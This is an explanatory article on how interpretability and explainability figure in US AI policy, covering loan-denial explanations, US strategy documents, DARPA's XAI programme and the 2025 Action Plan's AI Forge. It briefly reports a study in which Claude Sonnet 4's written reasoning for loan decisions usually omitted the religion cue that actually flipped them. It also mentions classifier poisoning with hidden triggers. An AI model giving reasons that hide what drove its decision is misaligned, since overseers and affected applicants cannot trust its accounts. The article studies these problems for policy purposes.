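# Claims about interpretability in AI policy debates, government strategies and legislation

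## What interpretability means and how a claim about it could affect policy

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs. Researchers also use the word for the work of increasing that understanding. It began as a technical speciality and now appears in government strategies, bills, research budgets and testimony to legislators, because officials want to know whether they can rely on systems that even their developers only partly understand. People who bring it up there often mean different things by it. It is usually harder to establish whether their claims changed any policy than whether the claims were true.

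### Why developers cannot read their own models

A neural network, the kind of model behind most of today's AI, is a very long calculation. A sentence or a loan application goes in as a list of numbers. The network combines these with its own stored numbers, called parameters or weights, through multiplication and addition. A large model has billions of weights. The numbers that come out stand for a word, a score or a decision. Engineers don't choose the weights themselves but use a training program to set them. The weights start out random, and the program compares the network's outputs with examples, such as the actual next word in a text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only this training process, and that in almost all cases they do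 not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Neural networks are called "black boxes" because people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an output from their workings. The term is slightly misleading, since the developer can inspect every weight and every intermediate number that the network computes on the way to an answer. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, observes that one can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision and still fail to understand it. Commercial secrecy is a different problem, because if a company published its private weights, anyone who downloaded them would face the same unlabelled numbers.

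Older software was easier to understand. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. The site's writers campaign on the dangers of AI and have a reason to stress the difference between such programs and neural networks, but Ball, who is wary of regulation, describes neural networks in much the same way, as things people grow more than design.

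Most neurons, the small computing units in a network, are hard to label individually because each responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and report similar trouble with larger components. Ball recounts an exception, in which OpenAI researchers looking inside very small language models found a neuron that seemed to hold the model's information about Canada.

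People who claim to understand a model may also mean different levels of understanding. If Anyone Builds It compares asking how a model works to asking how a car's differential works. An answer about quantum fields would be true but useless, because the person asking wants to know about the gears. A developer knows all of a network's arithmetic, so "we know exactly how these models work" can be true of the arithmetic. Knowing which parts of that arithmetic make the model turn down a particular applicant is like knowing about the gears, and research on this is still at an early stage.

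### Explanations and mechanisms

Explainability is the capacity to give a person, such as a user or someone refused a loan, a reason for an output that they can understand. It is judged by whether that person understands the reason. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method, and it may not match what the model computed. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to find which of them cause its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for success, under which researchers understand a network when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another goal, such as controlling it.

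Approaches to interpretability have different aims. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees. Others work with large networks and developed attribution methods, which score each input by its effect on one output, to answer what Sharkey and colleagues phrase as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. Official texts do not always distinguish between these approaches.

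### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and refuses everyone above a cut-off. One refused applicant has a late payment, several recent inquiries from lenders, a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning she is using most of her available credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives numbers for such a case. The model's score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability. The late payment raises the score by 3 and the inquiries by 2.5. The short history and the high utilisation raise it by 4, but only when they occur together.

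In the United States, the applicant is entitled to a notice with the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses the regulation's sample reasons, which are equally terse, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". The applicant can see from such a list where to look for a mistake or an improvement, but not how much each factor weighed.

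The bank has to choose which reasons to list, and a feature-attribution score is one way to do it. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a version called Baseline Shapley in 2020, and a team at Wells Fargo applied it to loan refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The method starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. The bank replaces the reference applicant's factors with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score moves each time. It repeats this for every possible order, of which there are 24 with four factors, and averages the results. The late payment adds 3 in every order and the inquiries add 2.5. Of the two interacting factors, whichever is replaced second adds the full 4 and the other adds nothing. Each is second in half the orders, so each averages 2.

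| Factor | Share of the score gap under Baseline Shapley | Fall in the score if this factor alone were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The shares add up to 9.5, the whole gap between the two applicants, so in that sense the method has worked perfectly. But a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payment and the inquiries, and omit the two factors whose correction would help most. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If she had missed the cut-off by 3.5, fixing that error alone would have got her the loan, while removing either of the listed problems alone would not.

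Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that the bank should rank factors by the right-hand column instead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so a ranking by single corrections would attribute the penalty to neither. The result also depends on the choice of reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour one near the approval line, whereas the Wells Fargo illustration used a comfortably favourable profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a study of a similar calculation, describes another limit, which is that the method scores mixtures of two people's records without checking that the mixture is plausible. When the shares add up to the exact total, this confirms little more than that they account for the chosen comparison.

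The bank can do all of this by running the model many times on altered applications, without looking inside the network. A researcher studying the internal computations would want to know where the network combines the history and utilisation figures, which step turns them into a joint penalty, and whether disabling that step removes the penalty.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did a study of this general kind on language models acting as mortgage underwriters, which are quite different from ordinary credit-scoring models. Both work at the Bank of England, but the views in the paper are their own. They created 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one applicant had a name associated with White Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27 per cent of the first group and 27.13 per cent of the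 second. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, which were divided almost equally between those favouring the first group and those favouring the second.

Inside the model, however, the average gap between the two groups' internal numbers grew from layer to layer, reaching about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer before dropping to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of this gap to the model's internal numbers while it processed 32 White-named applications that it had approved. At the highest multiple, 40, nearly all the approvals turned into refusals when the change was made in certain middle layers. Shifting the numbers for Black-named applications in the opposite direction had little effect, as did using gaps computed from names within one racial group. This is good evidence that the model holds information about race that can change a decision, but weaker evidence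 that the information affects decisions in everyday use. By their figures, the gap at one of the sensitive layers is about 1 per cent of the size of the internal numbers, so adding 40 times the gap is a very large change. The near-equal approval rates also suggest that the information had little influence without this intervention.

In this case, the internal study found something that the other two methods would have left out, and they would have been right to do so. Swapping the names hardly changed the decisions, so an attribution score would on average give the name almost no weight, and a truthful notice would not list it. A refused applicant could not use the finding either, but it matters to someone who worries that a later user might cause the suppressed information to influence decisions.

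Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, a popular tool meant to separate a network's internal numbers into individually meaningful concepts, but it did not pick out any concept related to race. Conversely, a bank whose researchers had failed in this way could still compute attribution scores and send its notices. A notice can even be exact without either method. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file, the CFPB requires it to name the bankruptcy, which is the complete reason for the refusal.

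People can also ask a language model to explain its decisions, but a fluent explanation is poor evidence that anyone knows why the model decided as it did. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning that models write before they answer. When they varied a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 simulated loan applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of cases and otherwise discussed the applicant's finances.

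When an official hears that a model is "explainable", the word could mean any of these things. Lenders could meet a legal duty to give reasons without any advance in mechanistic interpretability, and a breakthrough in that field might not help people who want to know why they were refused a loan.

### From a mention to a decisive claim

Claims about interpretability can matter to policy in very different degrees, and a four-step scale helps to sort them.

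1. A document names interpretability, explainability or the black-box problem. The text itself is enough to establish this.
2. Its authors reason from a claim about the subject to a conclusion about policy. The evidence is in their stated reasons: a preamble, a list of findings, an argument in testimony.
3. A government adopts a rule or commits money. This takes a legal or budget record, such as a statute in force, a signed contract or an appropriation. In US budgeting an authorisation only permits spending up to a sum, and an appropriation provides the money.
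4. The claim was decisive, meaning that without it the rule or the funding would probably have been different. Here one needs drafts from before and after the claim reached the people deciding, or their own account of why they decided, and one has to rule out rival explanations. The provision may have existed already, or other reasons may have been enough to carry it.

The scale is not quite a ladder, because a legislature can require explanations without making any claim about the state of the science.

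A mention of interpretability in a policy document doesn't show that it influenced the policy. Strategy papers list dozens of topics, drafters copy phrases from earlier documents, and a justification can be added after the decision. Even when a document argues from a claim about interpretability, the same claim can support different policies. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the opacity of models to argue for public research money, standard disclosures and possible tax credits. Ball starts from the same opacity but warns that rules expecting perfect explainability will age badly. He was responding to the US Senate's Roadmap for AI Policy, which argued that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. The roadmap encouraged committees to "consider" requirements for explainability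 but did not adopt any itself.

The loan notice shows how the fourth step can fail even when a regulator has made the argument in an official document. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB wrote that some "black-box" models make it difficult or impossible to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. It concluded that lenders may not use models that leave them unable to give accurate reasons. In 2025 the bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents. America's Credit Unions reported in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons stayed in force, and a 2026 revision of the regulation also left it in place, according to Shanklin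 and colleagues. The claim about opaque models probably explains why the bureau issued the circular, but not why the duty exists, since Congress created it in 1976.

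## US federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024 the White House, Congress and a national commission produced a series of documents on federal AI policy. Nearly all of them mention explainability or interpretability, usually in a sentence or a paragraph. A few gave an agency a task or a deadline, but none set aside money for the subject. The main federal spending on it in those years came from a military research programme that DARPA had begun planning before the first of these documents appeared.

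### The 2016 research plan

In October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, which had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. It wanted the plan to steer future spending towards areas that industry was likely to neglect. Explainability comes up in two of the plan's seven strategies.

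The main passage is a five-sentence paragraph under the fourth strategy, on safety and security. The council called explainability a key research challenge because many algorithms, including those based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), were opaque to users and few methods existed for explaining their results. It gave the example of doctors, who need explanations to justify a diagnosis or treatment. The council wrote that decision trees have built-in explanations but "are generally less accurate". It concluded that researchers must develop systems that can explain their results to users.

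The other passage is a single sentence under the third strategy, which covers ethics and law. It says researchers must learn to design systems whose decisions are "transparent and easily interpretable by humans", so that people can examine them for bias. "Interpretable" here describes a decision that a person can follow. Neither passage proposes research into the internal computations of a network for its own sake, and neither names a responsible agency, sets a deadline or specifies an amount of funding. The plan ends with two recommendations, one for a framework to coordinate AI research and one for a study of the AI workforce.

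### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, formulated its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016, two months before the White House plan. A day later, the programme's manager presented bidders with a complete design, including team sizes, likely costs and a four-year schedule, in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016).

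The White House had commissioned its plan only that June, so the programme cannot have been a response to it. The programme could have influenced the plan, since John Launchbury, who ran the DARPA office responsible for XAI, sat on the task force that drafted it. But no evidence shows that he supplied the paragraph on explainability. That paragraph does not mention the programme, although the plan highlights other DARPA projects elsewhere, including the one that led to Apple's Siri. The plan may have made it easier to keep the programme funded after 2016, but DARPA's 2018 and 2019 budget entries for the programme do not cite the plan.

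#### What DARPA wanted to pay for

Gunning argued that machine-learning models were opaque and hard for people to understand, and that this would limit their usefulness. Two years later, DARPA's budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), said that developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI unless it could explain itself in a way that service members could understand. DARPA thus treated opacity as a reason to spend money so that the armed forces could use more AI, whereas later documents often treat it as a reason for caution.

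The programme was for end users, whom Gunning defined as people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions. He had in mind analysts who search large collections of video and images for items of interest, and operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions. They should be able to learn from the system why it had made a choice, when it was likely to fail and when to trust it. Gunning and Aha later explained in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA had preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that people could use and was interested in the psychology of explaining.

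Bidders could take one of three technical routes. "Deep explanation" meant modifying a neural network so that it learned features a person could recognise. "Interpretable models" were more structured models whose reasoning a person could follow directly. "Model induction", a form of post hoc explanation, meant treating any existing model as a black box and inferring a simpler, explainable model from its behaviour. Deep explanation is the closest of the three to the study of a network's internals, but like the others it aimed to produce something to show the user.

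Gunning introduced the routes with a chart that placed deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the opposite end. The chart reflects the same belief as the council's remark about decision trees, though Gunning labelled its explainability scale "notional". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticised the chart in 2019, arguing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful data, such as criminal or credit records. A result from inside the programme also counts against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation he gave as a later manager of the programme, Turek described how a team at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation technique to check an image classifier's first guesses. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, and by 1.4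 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft.

#### Teams and money

Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams, each combining machine-learning researchers with specialists in how people use computers. Each team would cost about $0.8 million to $2 million a year. Another team would review psychological theories of explanation and build a computational model from them. A separate evaluator would design the tests.

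DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA's 2018 budget exhibit records $11.1 million for the program in fiscal year 2017. The next year's exhibit, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), gives $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and requests $26.05 million for 2020. If Congress granted that request in full, the first four years cost about $73 million. XAI was a substantial part of DARPA's applied AI work, taking a quarter of its budget project for AI and human-machine cooperation in 2018. It was small compared with the $1.1 billion that the whole government spent on AI research in 2015.

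In 2018 DARPA described a new programme, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI. Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee that learning systems would stay within safe limits, using mathematical verification, simulation and monitoring. The emphasis had moved from telling users about a system to constraining what it could do. For 2020 DARPA requested $25.55 million for Assured Autonomy, nearly as much as for XAI.

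#### How DARPA tested explanations, and what it found

In Gunning's evaluation design, a user received a recommendation and an explanation, then made a decision based on them. An analyst decided which flagged items to pursue, and an operator reviewed a drone's simulated missions and decided which future tasks to give it. The evaluator would ask users how clear and useful the explanation was, and test whether they could predict what the system would do, whether their own decisions improved, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Finding and correcting the system's mistakes counted as "extra credit". The evaluator would also run existing machine-learning techniques for comparison. Teams chose their own problems in the first phase and were to work on common ones in the second, because results on different problems would be hard to compare.

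None of these measures directly tests whether an explanation matches what the model computed. The prediction test comes closest, because people given a false explanation should predict the model's behavior badly. Clarity ratings do not reveal false explanations, because a wrong explanation can still be clear.

By Turek's count, 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, about 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations helped people perform a task only if it was difficult enough, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. Users' trust rose significantly further when they could also give the system advice, as in a self-driving study where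 people supplied written rules that the car then followed.

Gunning had told bidders that explainable AI would be "essential" for people to understand, trust and manage the new systems. Turek's conclusions are more modest, and he gave no effect sizes, so they do not show how much a typical explanation helped. It was also hard to say what had improved. In one study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists well-chosen examples of what the algorithm had learned. The radiologists came to predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which could help them catch its errors but is not the same as diagnosing patients better.

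The programme came to include more kinds of user over time. Gunning named only the end user in 2016, but Turek's list also included developers, who need finer detail to fix a system, and regulators, who need to see that its decisions meet the rules. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool to help people check whether someone had "poisoned" an image classifier by tampering with its training so that a hidden trigger makes it fail. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone. Safety researchers now want mechanistic interpretability for this sort of problem, but the tool worked by altering images and observing the classifier's responses.

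DARPA planned for the programme to end with a library of software modules that defence contractors and companies could develop further, according to its web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

### From the 2019 plan to the National AI Initiative Act

President Donald Trump's first administration updated the research plan in June 2019, and the trade press covered the update as a new push for openness. Miliard reported in *Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity* that the White House wanted "explainable" systems in healthcare instead of black boxes. HealthExec's *8 AI strategies the White House plans to pursue, push* compared the plan to the administration's campaign for transparent hospital prices, citing a passage on how researchers "must learn how to design these systems". That wording comes from the 2016 plan's sentence on bias. The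 council had kept the Obama-era text and added to it, so readers of the coverage could easily have mistaken an inherited sentence for a new priority.

In 2020, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance asking agencies that regulate private uses of AI to promote systems that were trustworthy, auditable and explainable. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of American, British and European documents, points out that the guidance relied on impact analyses, public consultation and risk assessments to achieve this, rather than the technical methods that DARPA was funding.

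Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI outside defence and national security. One of its nine principles is that AI should be "understandable", which means agencies must ensure that subject-matter experts, users and others, as appropriate, can sufficiently understand how their applications operate and what they produce. Agencies had to inventory their AI uses and then either bring any that violated the order into compliance or retire them. The order came closer to a working rule on explainability than any other executive document of the period. Its weakness is that it does not define sufficient understanding, so an agency could settle for a staff manual when a stricter official might demand reasons for each output.

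A few weeks later the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of the annual defence bill. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability and interpretability. Nannini and colleagues record that NIST published it in January 2023. The Act required NIST only to define these terms, and it authorised money for NIST's AI work in general, with no separate amount for this part of it.

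The Act's effect is hard to judge, even at NIST. It required the institute to produce a framework, but NIST would probably have kept working on definitions without it. The institute had already placed explainability under trustworthiness in a 2019 standards plan, and in 2021 it published two papers on the subject, one on the psychology of explanation and the other proposing principles for explainable systems. Nannini and colleagues found that the framework included little of this work, and they thought it treated explainability too coarsely to guide anyone.

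### From commission report to national security memorandum

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president, and the commission ran until October 2021. Its final report, published in March 2021, recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Explainability was a minor item among the research topics the commission wanted the government to support, included as a way for users to tell whether a system was working as intended. The commission did not specify how much funding should go to it.

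Nannini and colleagues criticise the earlier documents for treating explainability as a research matter and giving little thought to the rights of people affected by automated decisions. They see a partial remedy in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Under the heading "Notice and Explanation", the Blueprint calls for people to get clear and timely explanations of automated decisions, suited to the purpose, the audience and the level of risk. This extends the loan notice's notion of explanation to automated systems generally.

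The Blueprint also contains the most demanding statement on interpretability in any of these documents. Where a decision has serious consequences, as in criminal justice, it calls for explanation to be built into the design, so that a system's full behaviour can be explained in advance. This meant using only fully transparent models, without relying on interpretation after the decision. The Blueprint was a non-binding white paper, but if an agency had made this standard a rule, the rule would have excluded neural networks from such uses, because nobody could meet it for a large network in 2022.

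In May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council published the third version of the research plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). It kept the eight strategies from 2019 and added a ninth on international cooperation. Explainability was again one of many research topics. Like the earlier versions, the plan could set priorities but not fund research.

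By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the White House was more concerned with frontier models. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training, their security and the results of adversarial tests. A developer could comply with this rule without knowing anything about how its model worked internally. Biden wrote in the order that the government would have to navigate AI's "opacity and complexity" while it dealt with security risks. On explanation, though, the order only encouraged independent regulators to consider clarifying what they expected of the companies they oversee, including the companies' ability to explain their use of AI models.

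The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum directed several agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce and the National Science Foundation, to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. Under the memorandum, this research "may include" interpretability, formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves), privacy technology and several other subjects, so an agency could comply without funding interpretability research.

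| Document | Sense of explainability or interpretability | Task, deadline or sum attached | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan, 2016 | Reasons for users; decisions people can check for bias | None | Replaced in 2019 |
| Research plan, 2019 | The same, in text kept from 2016 | None | Replaced in 2023 |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Operations and outputs that experts and users can understand | Agencies must list their uses and fix or retire those that fall short | Trump left it in place on returning to office in 2025 |
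| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Both words, for NIST to define | Two years for NIST; no separate sum | In force |
| Commission's final report, 2021 | Users' ability to tell whether a system works as intended | Recommendation only | Advisory; the commission has closed |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Reasons for people affected; transparent models where stakes are high | None | Never binding |
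| Research plan, 2023 | One property of trustworthy AI | None | The White House recommended a new version in 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Companies' ability to explain their use of models | Encouragement to regulators | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| National security memorandum, 2024 | A branch of safety research, undefined | Optional part of research that agencies must prioritise | Trump ordered a review of all Biden-era memoranda in January 2025 |

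The research plan and the 2020 Act were both due for renewal when Congress returned to the subject in January 2026. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing, lists an updated research plan among the administration's recommendations and says the hearing would inform the Act's reauthorisation.

### When the meaning changed

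The meaning of interpretability and related terms shifts over these eight years, though no document says so. Until 2023, the person who needs to understand the AI is nearly always someone who uses or is affected by its output, such as a doctor, a drone operator, an official or an applicant. The October 2024 memorandum lists interpretability as a research subject, alongside formal methods, as a means of making AI safe, without referring to a user. It doesn't define the term, so it isn't certain that its drafters meant the study of model internals. The change was clear by July 2025, when the 2025 AI Action Plan called for work on interpretability, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee glosses as "understanding how AI systems work". The shift in executive strategy therefore falls between late 2024 and mid-2025.

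It was more a change of emphasis than a discovery. The council had already placed explainability under safety in 2016, and DARPA's deep-explanation teams were modifying the internals of neural networks from 2017. The later documents dropped the assumption that such work would produce an explanation for a user.

### What these documents can prove

A strategy paper is good evidence that senior officials thought a problem worth naming by the date of publication, and it records the reason they gave. The papers from 2016 to 2024 show that three administrations, from both parties, considered opaque AI a problem. Over that period, their concern moved from the users of ordinary systems towards the safety of frontier models.

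The strategy documents are much weaker evidence that claims about interpretability changed anyone's decisions. The 2019 plan shows that a sentence can carry over from one administration to the next because nobody removed it. The 2024 memorandum shows that a presidential directive can include a topic without requiring any agency to spend money on it. DARPA's programme had both funding and a stated reason, and the claim that machine-learning models were opaque was probably decisive there, since without it the programme would have had no problem to solve. But DARPA had reached that conclusion by 2015, when the White House had no AI research plan for it to follow.

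## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the research programme that followed

The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, argued that people understand frontier models too poorly to rely on them in some military work, and recommended a research programme led by DARPA. Ten months later DARPA launched that programme, AI Forge, and cited the recommendation. This is the best-documented case of a claim about interpretability leading to a government programme, although by autumn 2026 AI Forge had published two research agendas and no awards.

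### The argument in the plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, discusses interpretability in a single paragraph among its recommendations for speeding up innovation. It says that engineers understand in general how large language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes it hard to predict how any particular system will behave, and therefore hard to use such systems in defence, national security or other work on which lives depend. The plan concludes that breakthroughs in interpretability research would let the United States get more out of AI in national security.

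In 2018, DARPA made almost the same case to Congress for its Explainable AI programme (XAI). The 2025 paragraph does not mention people who want reasons for a decision that affects them.

The first step of the argument was accurate in July 2025 and agreed with what Sharkey and colleagues had written earlier that year. The step from explanation to prediction is weaker. Engineers can learn a lot about what a system will do by testing it many times, even if they don't know why it does it. The White House relied on that approach in the next part of the plan, which recommends evaluations to measure how reliable AI systems are. Testing has limits, especially in situations nobody thought to test. Still, the drafters wrote as if poor explanation were the main source of unpredictability, and they gave no evidence for that.

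They recommended three actions:

- DARPA should launch a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models. AI control covers methods for keeping a system within its operators' intentions, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack.
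- The White House should give the same three subjects priority in its forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the successor to the 2023 research plan.
- Several departments should coordinate a hackathon in which American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

The plan set no budget or deadline for any of these. On the day of publication, Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* singled out the DARPA programme as particularly interesting, but noted that the plan was not an executive order and could only make recommendations. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the programme and hoped it would also address security problems that industry neglects, such as interactions among many AI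 agents. Jenny Marron, also at IAPS, observed that the three executive orders released with the plan dealt only with promoting AI. Because budgets and staff had been cut across the government, Marron expected agencies to face trade-offs in carrying out the rest of the plan.

### Where the passage came from

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting of the plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and received more than 10,000 public comments. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, took office in late March 2025, after organisations had begun submitting comments. In *Transcript*, a record of Kratsios's testimony to the House, Lima-Strong (2026) calls him an architect of the administration's AI roadmap. Dean Ball, whose essay on black boxes was discussed earlier, joined the office as an adviser that spring and has since described himself as the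 plan's main staff drafter.

The passage may therefore reflect Ball's views. In the Hyperdimensional essay, written before he took the job, Ball called mechanistic interpretability some of the most interesting research in AI and said that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he would have guessed two years before. But he doubted that anyone would ever explain a neural network completely. He relied on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that even a person who knows everything about such a system has to run it, or do an equal amount of work, to find out what it will do. Ball also quoted Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, on the possibility that most features in a network are too rare for current methods to find. He still expected engineers to make these systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

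The plan partly fits Ball's views. The White House asked for research and did not require companies to explain their models, as one would expect from someone who thought such requirements would become outdated. But Ball thought predictability could improve a great deal while full explanation stayed out of reach, whereas the drafters made prediction depend on explanation. His essay shows that he cared about the subject before he went to the White House, but not that he proposed the passage. By 2025 its premise was so common that a colleague or an outside adviser could easily have supplied it.

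The public comments do not settle the matter either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), whose guide to interpretability argued for public research money, told OSTP in a comment on 14 March that powerful systems should be reliable and stay under human control. This is close to the plan's concern, but the comment's first twelve recommendations are about medicine, cloud computing, biological and cyber defence, and the security of AI laboratories, and none proposes interpretability research.

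A memo published in June, six weeks before the plan, was closer to it in substance. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) argued that governments and companies would need confidence in AI tools before they could benefit from them, and that this required research on "understanding and evaluating emergent AI behaviors and capabilities". Kraprayoon worked at IAPS, which had also answered the White House's call for comments. As in the plan, the reasoning is that poor understanding leads to a lack of confidence, and so to lost benefits. However, the wording is different, and the memo could have come too late to influence the draft.

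The plan has footnotes elsewhere but none in this paragraph. Even a comment with identical wording would be weak evidence of influence, because many of the 10,000 submissions probably described AI as a black box. The record shows which office made the claim and who probably drafted it, but not where the claim came from.

### From a recommendation to AI Forge

Interpretability remained a White House research priority after the plan came out. In September 2025 Kratsios and Russell Vought, the budget director, sent agency heads a memo on research priorities. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) quotes the memo as naming "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among the key areas for AI research. Agencies use such memos when they prepare their budgets, so this one could affect spending more directly than the plan could, but it too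 only set priorities.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to agree on which research problems mattered most for national security. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and other officials. DARPA published the result on 1 June 2026 and asked universities to describe what they could contribute. According to the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), there are fifteen research challenges, divided among interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

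The agenda itself, DARPA's *AI Forge*, quotes the plan's recommendation in a footnote and states that its roadmap built on the plan's guidance and on "conversations with its authors". Such evidence is rare. With most strategy papers, one can only guess from dates and wording whether an agency paid attention. DARPA has not published the content of those conversations, so they may have covered interpretability in detail or hardly at all.

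DARPA gave a reason for public spending that was not in the White House's paragraph: companies underfund problems specific to national security because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is plausible for military systems that have to work with old equipment and pass strict certification, but less convincing for the study of model internals, because companies were already doing that research. Ball's essay describes Anthropic as having advanced it considerably and mentions findings from OpenAI. DARPA anticipated the objection by promising to complement commercial work rather than duplicate it.

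Universities mostly lack access to the largest models and the computers to run them, and AI Forge is supposed to provide both. The type of access matters for interpretability because a researcher who pays to use a company's model over the internet normally sees its answers but not its weights or internal numbers. The Action Plan's section on open models notes that academics often need a model's weights for rigorous experiments. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's contractor-run website, tells applicants that the first round of projects will use cloud services and that they should estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. It does not promise access to the internals of the companies' own models. Teams could rent computers and study openly published models, but if that is all they can do, their findings may not apply to the systems that the armed forces buy.

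### The five interpretability challenges

In the agenda, DARPA defines interpretability to include the behaviour and effects of AI systems as well as their mechanisms. Its five interpretability challenges therefore involve quite different kinds of work.

| Challenge | What researchers would try to do | Whether they need to see inside the model |
|---|---|---|
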